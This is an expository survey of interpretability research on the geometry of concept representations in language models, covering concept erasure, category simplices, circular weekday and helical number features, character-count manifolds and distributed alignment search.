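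In practice, too, a non-linear classifier can recover what linear erasure leaves behind. After INLP had reduced linear classifiers to guessing on GloVe, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, although another non-linear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method that works against a neural network by moving each vector along that network's gradient. The direction of removal differs from one vector to the next, and the space keeps all its dimensions, so the method can't be used to count the dimensions a concept takes up. Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can erase a concept against every non-linear probe without wrecking the representation, unless they know in detail how the data was generated.

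The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole, so a concept may remain readable within part of it. Suppose that female nurses and male surgeons sit at 1 on some axis, and male nurses and female surgeons at −1. If the four groups are the same size, men and women have the same average, but among nurses alone the axis separates men from women perfectly. This may explain a result that Belrose and colleagues found in a set of online biographies. They measured how much more often a classifier recognised the right profession for one gender than for the other. Erasing gender from BERT's representations reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased representations.

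Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem and, in their biography experiments, trained each INLP classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. They were trying to erase gender separately within each of 28 professions. This is a harder task and can take more than one dimension, but at most 28, one for the difference in means within each profession. They used 300 classifiers for BERT, more than ten times that number.

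### Categories as simplices

For a concept with k values, the number of dimensions that must be erased depends on the model, because the averages for those values may span fewer than k − 1 dimensions. The polytope account by Park and co-authors makes a prediction about this at the model's output, where each token y has an unembedding vector. They write this vector as g(y), after changing coordinates so that the token vectors are centred and have equal variance in every direction.

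Their earlier theory needed pairs such as king and queen, but "animal" has no natural opposite. They therefore asked what a vector for "is an animal" should do when someone adds it to the final activation. It should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. Adding αℓ changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by

α ℓ · (g(dog) − g(cat))

which is zero for all α only if the two words have the same dot product with ℓ. All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with the vector, and in suitable coordinates all other words have a dot product of zero. This shared value gives the vector a natural length, so that vectors for different concepts can be added and subtracted.

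A category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} then corresponds to the shape whose corners are the vectors of its members. According to the poster *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, k vectors form a simplex (a shape with k corners that fills k − 1 dimensions) if, for any set of probabilities over the k values, some context leads the model to assign exactly those probabilities. The vectors for the four kinds of animal would then form a tetrahedron.

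Hierarchical relations between concepts appear as perpendicular vectors. Since all animals have the same dot product with the animal vector, the difference between any two animal words is perpendicular to that vector. Park and co-authors prove that the vectors from "mammal" to "bird" and from "animal" to "mammal" are also perpendicular to "animal". For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) for animal, (1, 1, 0) for mammal and (1, 0, 1) for bird fit this pattern.

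Because the levels are perpendicular, their dimensions add up. If organisms are divided into plants and animals, animals into the four kinds above, and mammals into dogs, elephants and tigers, the three levels take 1, 3 and 2 dimensions, or 6 in all. That is one fewer than the seven groups at the ends of the branches, so the hierarchy changes the arrangement of the dimensions without changing their number.

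To test the theory, the team used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary. For each category, they estimated a vector from some of its words and measured how far other words extended along it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for non-members. For most noun categories, members not used in the estimate scored near 1 and random words near 0. The pattern disappeared when the team shuffled the vectors among the words. Results for Llama 3 8B were largely similar.

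### Shuffled words and real hierarchies

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that the findings of right angles and polytopes are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, and that random data give similar results. This objection is stronger against one finding than the other.

The fact that random vectors are nearly perpendicular isn't enough to produce the hierarchical pattern. If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between a and b − a is −0.71, far from zero. In a reply to the critics, Park cites a baseline in which the right angles disappeared when each category was given a random parent. He also recomputed the critics' example of sadness and joy, neither of which includes the other. The cosine between the vector for sadness and its difference from the vector for joy was 0.68, close to the 0.71 that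 two unrelated vectors would give.

But shuffled words did produce right angles when one set included the other, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that all token vectors are perpendicular with length one, and that the vector for a set is the average of its members. Let p be the average of N words and c the average of a smaller set drawn from them. Then

p · p = 1/N, c · p = 1/N, so p · (c − p) = 0

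The result would be the same if the words were "dog", "sandwich" and "running", but it depends on using the same words to estimate both c and p. With separate words, c · p is 0 and p · (c − p) is −1/N, so p and c − p are no longer perpendicular.

For this second test, Park's team split the words before estimating the vectors. The real vectors were still at right angles, but the shuffled ones no longer were. This is good evidence that the geometry reflects meaning and doesn't come only from sets sharing words.

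The simplices can't be defended in the same way. Four random vectors in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B also form a tetrahedron, so finding one shows little more than that the vectors don't lie in a plane. Park replied that the team's contribution was to define vectors with lengths, from which polytopes follow, and acknowledged that real words scatter somewhat around the corners. A category whose k values spanned fewer than k − 1 dimensions would be more informative. The days of the week, for example, form a circle.

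The theory also covers only the output layer and single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchy to intermediate layers and to names such as Babe Ruth, who belongs to the category of baseball players. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a different explanation for the pattern. Using only how often words occur near each other in text, it predicts that the leading principal components of word vectors separate broad categories before finer ones, and it finds the same order in large language models. On this account, the hierarchy is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. Words for birds may share a position in the space because they occur near similar words in text, whether or not the model ever uses the category "bird" to choose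 its next word.

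## Days, numbers and character counts: circles and curves

Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, mostly in a plane, although a category with seven values can take up as many as six dimensions. They arrange numbers, and positions in a line of text, along related curves. Researchers can also suggest why a model would use more than one dimension, since it can shift a quantity or compare two quantities by rotating a curve. These examples are therefore the strongest evidence that some features don't reduce to single directions.

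### Irreducible features

To make precise their idea of a reducible feature, one that splits into simpler parts, Engels and colleagues consider how a feature's values are distributed over all the text in which it is active. One can rotate and shift the plane and call the new coordinates a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift give either

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

or

p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b)

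The upper equation means that the two coordinates are statistically independent. The lower one describes a mixture in which a share w of the values lies exactly on the line b = 0.

Suppose that Monday is at 0° on a circle of radius one, and each later day is a seventh of a turn (51.4°) further on. Wednesday is then at (−0.22, 0.97) and Saturday at (−0.22, −0.97). If the first coordinate is −0.22, the second must be one of these two values, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. Showing that the circle isn't a mixture is harder. On a strict reading, seven isolated points would count as a mixture, because a line passes through any two of them.

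Real activations scatter, so neither equation ever holds exactly, and the team turned both into scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one number reveals about another, and is zero if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin band:

M = max over v and c of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

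Here f is a point of the feature, v is a direction, c is a shift, and ε = 0.1 sets the width of the band. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. If the points are equally likely and have no scatter, the band can hold two of seven points, or 29%, but two of three points, or 67%. Irreducibility is therefore a matter of degree, and values that fall between the days would make the circle look less like a mixture.

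Both scores describe where activations lie, not how the model uses them. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues offer a causal alternative. They look for the smallest subspace where copying the contents from any prompt to any other always changes the second prompt's answer to match the first's. That definition depends on a chosen set of prompts, so it is unsuitable for an open-ended search.

### Circles for days and months

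The team searched for such features by clustering SAE latents, sorting about 25,000 from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and the 65,536 from layer 8 of Mistral 7B into about 2,700. GPT-2 had circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, and Mistral had circles for days and months. When the team ranked the GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two scores, the days came 9th, and the months and years were both in the top 28.

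The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is active. The circle's radius changes with this strength, so the shape resembles the surface of a cone and the "two-dimensional" feature varies in three dimensions.

In his 2024 note for Anthropic, Chris Olah suggested using continuity to tell a multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that occur together. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test at layer 30 of Mistral. Phrases that placed an event very early on a given day moved the activation towards the previous day, and very late phrases moved it towards the next. Tokens for "winter" also fell between December and January. These observations support continuity, but they don't show that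 the model uses the intermediate positions.

The team inspected roughly 500 clusters for GPT-2 and 2,000 for Mistral by eye but found few other clear cases. They could not tell whether multidimensional features are rare, have more than two dimensions or are missed by their clustering method.

### Two days after Saturday

If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, then moving n days forward rotates a point (x, y) on the circle by θ = 360° × n/7:

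x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

For a shift of two days, θ is 102.9°, its cosine is −0.22 and its sine is 0.97. Saturday, at (−0.22, −0.97), moves to x′ = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1 and y′ = −0.22 + 0.22 = 0. This is Monday's position, so the rotation wraps from the end of the week to the start without a special rule.

The first coordinate alone isn't enough for this calculation. Wednesday and Saturday share the value −0.22, but two days later they become Friday and Monday, which have different values. Numbering the days from 0 to 6 along a line gives each day its own value, but adding 2 to Saturday gives 7, which is past the end. Rearranging the days on the line doesn't help, because a rule of the form x′ = ax + b that maps seven points on a line onto themselves can only leave them all in place or reverse their order. Neither of these moves every day forward by one and Sunday back to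 Monday.

A nonlinear layer could still store a table of answers for days on a line, or for any other arrangement. The circle's advantage is that one linear map moves all seven days correctly. The map differs for each n, however, so a model that reads both the day and the number of days from its prompt has to combine two angles. This involves products, as in

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

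and so still requires a nonlinear step.

Engels and colleagues tested models on all 49 combinations of a weekday and a duration of one to seven days, and on the 144 corresponding questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Asked which day is two days after Saturday, Mistral correctly answered Monday and Llama answered Tuesday. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to use them for this task.

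Most of Mistral's errors resemble a rotation that stops one step short. Its answer was one day too early in 13 of its 18 errors on weekdays, and one month too early in 17 of its 19 errors on months. But counting the starting day or month as the first would also produce this pattern. A rotation by seven days should return every day to itself, yet Mistral got all seven questions that added seven days wrong, so it doesn't compute a clean rotation for every duration.

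### Interventions on the circle

To test whether the models use the circle, the team trained a linear probe to predict a day's two circle coordinates from the five leading principal components of its activation. They then set these coordinates to those of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. For comparison, they copied either the five components or the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, or replaced the whole activation with the average. They measured the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, so a negative number means the new answer became more likely than the old.

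Across 294 interventions on weekdays and 1,584 on months, changing only the circle in early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation, and usually worked better than copying the five components. For weekdays at layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.58, compared with −2.01 when the team used the plane they had found by clustering SAE latents. This plane carried over better to layer 6, where the average difference was −2.32, compared with 0.03 for the probe trained on layer 8.

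The circle intervention may have outperformed the five-component intervention partly because it averaged out everything else in the activation. The five-component intervention left the rest in place, where it could still push the model towards the original day. These results show that two dimensions are enough, but they don't show whether one would be, because none of the baselines changed only one coordinate.

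A further experiment comes closer to showing that the model uses both coordinates. At layer 5 of Mistral, the team set the activation to points throughout the plane, at radii from 0 to 2 and at 100 angles, and recorded the model's answer for each. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. If later layers used only one coordinate, the points producing each answer would form parallel stripes instead of sectors around the centre. The experiment tests how later layers use the activation, which a plot of activations cannot show.

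The answer may also lie on a circle. The team subtracted everything in layer 25 of Mistral that they could predict from the starting day alone or the duration alone, and what remained formed a circle ordered by the correct answer. They suggest that late MLPs compute the answer with a trigonometric method, but they didn't trace the computation.

### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, but the last digit of a number does. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J, the activations for the numbers 0 to 360 varied with clear periods of 2, 5 and 10, and for 0 to 99 the first principal component rose roughly in a straight line. The pair therefore modelled the activation for a number a as

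helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Linear regression supplies the matrix C, which converts these nine numbers into an activation. One of the nine is always zero, because sin(πa) vanishes for every whole number, so the helix needs at most eight dimensions.

A model could add 37 and 48 by adding their angles on each circle. With a period of 10, each unit is 36°, so 7 and 8 contribute 252° and 288°. Their sum, 540°, is one and a half turns, which corresponds to a last digit of 5. With a period of 100, each unit is 3.6°, and the angles sum to 306°, which corresponds to 85. This circle gives only a rough answer because 84 and 85 lie just 3.6° apart on it, but circles with shorter periods place neighbouring numbers further apart. All four periods divide 100, so 37 and 137 have the same position on every circle, and only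 the straight component distinguishes them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the fit by running a model on one sum and replacing the activation for its first number with the value the helix gives for another number. They then measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. They compared the helix with four alternatives: the full activation, its leading principal components, the circles without the straight component, and a polynomial in a. The table gives the rise for each fit at its best layer, as a percentage of the rise from the full activation, which stands in the last column:

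| Task | Helix (%) | Circles only (%) | Principal components (%) | Polynomial (%) | Rise from full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86 | 82 | 74 | 37 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 95 | 88 | 83 | 39 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83 | 78 | 96 | 83 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 66 | 62 | 85 | 62 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 113 | 114 | 102 | 90 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 for x | 68 | 65 | 71 | 44 | 6.70 |

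For addition and subtraction, the helix recovered more of the effect than the principal components did. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula doesn't succeed merely because it is flexible. Removing the helix's dimensions harmed addition roughly as much as removing the whole activation for *a*.

In GPT-J, the pair traced this process through the network. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert it into the answer. At some layers, this nine-parameter helix modelled the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did.

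The helix is a less complete account of numbers in general. It did worse than principal components on division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving for x, so models doing those tasks probably use structure that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't find how the MLPs turn two helices into one. They suspect a trigonometric identity like the one for weekdays, but some small transformers do circular addition differently, with the "Pizza" algorithm. The helix for a + b had a weaker causal role in Llama than in the other two models. Models that split numbers into separate digit tokens must need additional steps.

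It's also unclear whether the helix is one feature. For numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99, knowing whether a number is even doesn't help predict its remainder after division by 5. The parts of the helix with periods 2 and 5, taken alone, would therefore count as separate features under Engels and colleagues' definition. The circle of period 100 complicates this, because a position on it determines the number and therefore every other part of the helix.

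### Counting characters in a line

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of limited width. To predict where such a line breaks, a model has to estimate how many characters the line already contains, how many it can hold, and how long the next word is. The input gives none of these numbers directly. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks well.

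A single linear probe on the activations after layer 1 explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count (R² = 0.985). If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this would correspond to a typical error of about five characters. The 150 probes that the team trained to recognise individual counts have about the same error. One direction therefore seems about as good as many for reading the count.

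The average activations nevertheless form a curve rather than a straight line. The team averaged the activations at layer 2 for each of the 150 counts, and six principal components explained 95% of the variance in these averages. The curve twists through this six-dimensional subspace, but one number is enough to give a position along it. Researchers call such a curve a manifold, a term that also covers smooth surfaces.

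To check that the model uses this subspace, the team ablated the leading components in one early layer. This greatly worsened predictions only when the next token was a line break. That selectivity is more informative than the comparison with a random subspace, since ablating a random subspace usually removes little. They also took a prompt with 42 characters in its last line and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Replacing it only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The test compared six dimensions with the full average, so it doesn't show whether fewer would also have been enough.

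The main evidence for the role of the extra dimensions comes from how the model then detects that a line is almost full. Attention heads compare a vector from the current token with vectors from earlier tokens and attend most where the dot product is large. In this model, certain "boundary heads" compare the character count at the current token with the line width stored at an earlier line break. Their weights rotate the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is therefore large when the line is almost full, whatever its width.

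A circle shows how this works. Place count i at an angle of 2i degrees and width k at 2k degrees. A head that rotates the counts by 16° compares them by

score = cos(2(k − i − 8)°)

which is highest when exactly eight characters remain. If counts and widths were numbers on a line, the dot product would be i × k. A 50-character line with 8 characters remaining would then score 42 × 50 = 2,100, and an 80-character line with 20 remaining would score 60 × 80 = 4,800, although it is further from its end.

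The peak on this circle is too broad to be precise, since a line with 20 characters remaining still scores 0.91. Suppose the model adds a second circle that turns five times as fast and averages the two scores. The score at 20 then falls to 0.21, so the two extra dimensions make the comparison much sharper. But the faster circle completes a full turn every 36 characters, and the average climbs back to 0.65 when 44 characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues observed similar faint secondary peaks in the real representation, which they call "ringing". They showed that these peaks arise whenever one squeezes many values into a few dimensions while trying to keep distant values apart.

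A head can still compare numbers on a line if the activations also contain a constant. It can compare (i, 1) with (1, −k), and the dot product, i − k, rises steadily towards zero as the line of text fills. The team also argues against a line because 150 positions would either lie too close together or require very long vectors. For smaller ranges, the model seems to use something close to the simpler comparison. To decide whether the next word fits, it represents the characters remaining and the word's length in nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. In three dimensions, a plane separates words that fit from words that don't, and it predicted line breaks on real data with an AUC of 0.91.

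A single boundary head's output would be similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but their sum follows a curve that spaces the values evenly, in a plane that captures 92% of the variance. Similarly, several heads in the first layer each write almost along a line, and their sum forms the curve of character counts. Ablating a single head's direction would therefore remove only part of the representation.

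The researchers also used their account of the heads to mislead the model. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, drew the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and pairs that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

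### Describing a curve with single directions

The character count can also be described with single directions. The team's dictionary (a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder) contains ten latents for it, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters. For most counts, two latents are active, and their strengths show where the count lies between them. Rebuilding the activations from these ten latents reproduces the curve closely, apart from slight kinks. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports latents with similar hill-shaped responses in open models, which makes it less likely that such latents are peculiar to Claude.

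The count could therefore be described as ten single-direction features, one for each range, instead of a curve, but its representation would still have more than one dimension. The ten latents overlap with their neighbours, have negative cosines with others further away, and together trace a curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions. Removing one latent would remove part of the curve and some of its neighbours' signal, while erasing the count would still require removing the larger subspace. The two descriptions use different units to explain the model but imply roughly the same number of dimensions.

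Another difficulty is that the tiles' positions can be arbitrary. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten latents on points spread evenly around a circle, the latents spread out around it with no natural choice of directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that an SAE can slightly reduce its loss by covering a circle with more latents, which may leave fewer latents for rarer features. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes learned very similar ranges of character counts, although some latents split according to line width. The team suggests that the start of the line anchors the tiles. A circle has no such starting point, so the two findings are compatible.

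Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an SAE could represent a curve. It could use a few latents that span the curve's subspace and are all active everywhere on the curve, or many latents that each cover a small part of it. They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well a limited number of latents could rebuild curves for concepts such as dates, colours and temperatures. The fit kept improving as the number of latents rose well above the number of dimensions each curve occupied, so the SAEs had scattered the curves over many partly redundant latents. Among the latents for years, some responded to the final digit and were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

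This may explain why the search for circles found so few. Latents that cover different parts of one curve may point in different directions, and Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping latents by similarity of direction failed for days, colours and temperatures. Grouping them by whether they were active together unusually often or unusually rarely worked better, though the comparison used only three latents for each concept. With this second method, they recovered known curves without labels and found a new one, for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

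In the character-counting study, describing the count itself takes a similar number of parts whether the description uses latents or geometry. The difference is larger when the model compares two quantities. If ten latents represented the count and ten the line width, describing how a boundary head relates them would take a table of 100 weights, whereas the geometric description needs one rotation with a fixed offset. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity tax". The geometry also led to a prediction that a table of weights would not have suggested. After finding one boundary head, the team correctly predicted that there had to be others, because one head could not produce a sufficiently curved output.

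The latents were still essential to finding the geometry. The team first trained one-dimensional probes and made little progress, partly because they didn't yet know that the model stores the line width separately from the current count. Describing a curve also requires a known variable that gives the position along it. Character count is easy to measure, but most concepts lack such an obvious scale, and for them a list of latents may be the best description available.

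### Steering along a curve

If a model uses a curve to represent a concept, moving activations along the curve should affect its output differently from moving them in a straight line between two points on it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares the two paths on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The experiment moved activations in 50 steps from the average for one day to the average for another, such as from Tuesday to Friday. Probability shifted steadily from each day to the next along the fitted curve, whereas it jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line.

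The paper attributes the jumps to the straight line's path through the interior of the curve. On a perfectly flat circle, that path alone wouldn't cause jumps. The midpoint between Tuesday and Friday is close to the centre, but its angle still lies between Wednesday and Thursday, so a model that used only the angle would pass through the days in order. If the seven days were perpendicular vectors instead, the midpoint would contain equal parts of Tuesday and Friday and nothing of the days between. The jumps therefore suggest that the averages also differ outside the plane of the circle, or that the model responds to more than the angle. Olah had raised the first possibility in his note, where he warned that a clean picture in the leading principal components may omit detail that the model needs to distinguish nearby values.

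*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), as its title indicates, questions the circular account of weekdays. It fits a smooth closed curve σ through the average activations of the seven days, using all the model's dimensions. For a prompt about day s, whose average activation is c_s, it changes the activation a to

x = a + σ(u) − c_s

where u is a position along the curve. If u falls exactly on day t, then σ(u) = c_t, and the change is the ordinary difference in means between the two days. Steering from one named day to another therefore can't distinguish a continuous circle from seven separate directions. Only the positions between days can, and ordinary text seldom gives a model reason to use them. For character counts, by contrast, every whole number along the curve is a value that the model needs.

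## Swapping subspaces between inputs, and when the result misleads

Engels and colleagues had already found the circle of weekdays, so they could test it by replacing one day's coordinates with another's. A more general method starts with a guess about which variable a model computes, then uses gradient descent to look for a subspace that holds it. If the guess is right, copying the contents of that subspace from one input to another should change the answer just as changing the variable would. But the search can also succeed with directions that the model doesn't normally use.

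### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method as distributed alignment search (DAS). It begins with a hypothesis in the form of a small algorithm, such as "find out whether p is true and whether q is true, then answer yes if both are". The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions k, and runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source. An orthogonal matrix R rotates both activations into new coordinates. One then replaces the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates back and lets the base run continue. If the columns of V are the k directions that R picks out, the new activation is

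x′ = x_base + VVᵀ(x_source − x_base)

Setting x_source to zero turns this into the formula for ablation. Training adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to make the network's answer after the swap match the algorithm's answer after the same change to the algorithm's variable. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of input pairs for which the two answers match.

An example from Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation matters. A network receives p and q, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes

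h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The model answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. In the base input, p is false and q is true, so the activation is (−0.34, 0.94) and the answer is "false". In the source input, both are true, so the activation is (0.60, 1.28) and the answer is "true". Copying p from the source should therefore change the base's answer to "true". Copying only the neuron h₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The model represents p along the direction (0.94, 0.34), where the base has a component of 0 and the source has a component of 1. Swapping this component adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base activation, which gives (0.60, 1.28) and changes the answer to "true".

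The same swap works if p is true and q is false in the source. This is a better test because neither input makes the network answer "true" on its own, so the swap can only succeed by combining p from one input with q from the other.

The team then trained small networks on a task with four objects. The correct answer is "true" if the objects match in both the first and second pairs, as in (A, A, B, B), or in neither, as in (A, B, C, D). With 16 neurons per layer, swaps of the two equalities scored 88% with one dimension for each equality, 97% with two and 100% with eight. The best alignment with whole neurons reached 73%. These are scores on the training pairs, and a larger subspace has more ways to fit them. The rise from 88% to 100% therefore does not necessarily show that the network spreads an equality, which is a yes/no variable, over several dimensions.

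A perfect score can also leave it unclear which variable the subspace holds. The team fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, and found a 64-dimensional subspace that scored 100% for the variable "the first word entails the second" (as "dog" entails "mammal"). A second search, within this subspace, found a part that scored 97% for the identity of one of the words. BERT had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored about 51%, close to chance, so that network seemed to store the relation itself.

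### Comparing prices in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that Stanford researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions. They told it to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and it answered 85% of the questions correctly. They then compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly but use different intermediate variables. The best score for each appears below, next to the approximate score for a random rotation:

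| Variable swapped | Learned rotation | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca therefore seems to check the price against each limit.

With the original method, a researcher has to repeat the search for every value of k. Wu and colleagues let training choose the size instead. After the rotation, coordinate number j of the new activation is a mixture of the base and the source:

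new coordinate = (1 − m_j) × base + m_j × source

m_j = σ((j − a)/β) × σ((b − j)/β)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and a and b mark where the subspace starts and ends. The temperature β sets how blurred the edges are. For a = 0, b = 300 and β = 50, coordinate 310 has a weight of about 0.45, so moving b slightly changes the result and gradient descent can adjust b. β shrinks during training, so that by the end each coordinate is either swapped completely or not at all. At β = 1, coordinate 310 has a weight of almost zero.

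In successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the activation, or roughly 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions, which is a lot for the answer to a yes/no question. But the training objective rewards only correct answers after the swap and does not penalize size, so a smaller subspace might also work.

The subspaces also worked well on new prompts. A subspace trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 scored 94% on that range and 95% on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. Scores were 83% when the team inserted irrelevant text before the instruction, and the same when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". A subspace that only pushed the model towards the word "yes" should have failed that last test.

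### A swap that works through an idle direction

A successful swap might still misrepresent how the model works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Swapping from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives these results:

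| Direction swapped | Activation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁, or (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂, or (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃, or (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ combined, or (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap works as well as the one along h₃. The base and source activations differ by 2.83 along (0.71, 0.71, 0), entirely because of h₁. Adding 2.83 times this direction raises both h₁ and h₂ by 2, and the output weight on h₂ turns the increase in h₂ into the missing 4 in the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ "causally disconnected" and h₂ "dormant", and prove that a mixture of two such directions has the largest effect when it contains equal parts of each.

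A probe would succeed on h₁, and steering would succeed on h₂, although the network uses neither to copy its input. Here a swap combines these two mistakes rather than ruling them out, even though it depends on both how activations vary and what affects the output.

In this example, such a search could also overcount dimensions. The directions (0, 0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71, 0) are perpendicular, and swapping either one controls the output completely, so a researcher who found both might conclude that the network stores x in a plane. Swapping the whole plane at once would reveal the error, because it gives (3, 2, 5) and an output of 9 instead of 5.

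This can happen in the hidden layer of a transformer's MLP. In GPT-2 small, that layer has 3,072 entries, which a matrix converts into the 768 entries of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer therefore have no effect on anything later, though activations still vary along them.

### Names and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in a well-studied task. GPT-2 small receives a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store. The text stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model correctly continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 appeared to contribute little.

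Copying the position signal from a sentence that begins with "John and Mary" into one that begins with "Mary and John" should make the model answer "John", even though it normally completes both sentences with "Mary". The team used DAS to train one direction in the hidden layer of that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on new names, places and sentence templates. The table shows what percentage of the logit gap between the right and wrong names each swap removed on average, and how often the swap changed the model's answer to the wrong name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

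| What was swapped | Logit gap removed (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without the part that has no effect | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without the part that the later heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot affect the output eliminated most of the direction's effect, although removing such a part should make no difference. Copying the whole hidden layer even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream behaved as a real signal should. It had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, and only the heads identified in the earlier analysis wrote different values along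 it for the two name orders.

Larger subspaces had the same problem. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP's hidden layer removed 62% of the gap and changed 13% of the answers. The team then split each of the subspace's directions into a part with an effect and a part without, and swapped the span of all these parts. The figures fell to 17% and 2%. In the residual stream, swapping 100 dimensions changed 89% of the answers, and splitting the directions made little difference. Using more dimensions therefore improved the score in both places, including the MLP, where the swap was misleading.

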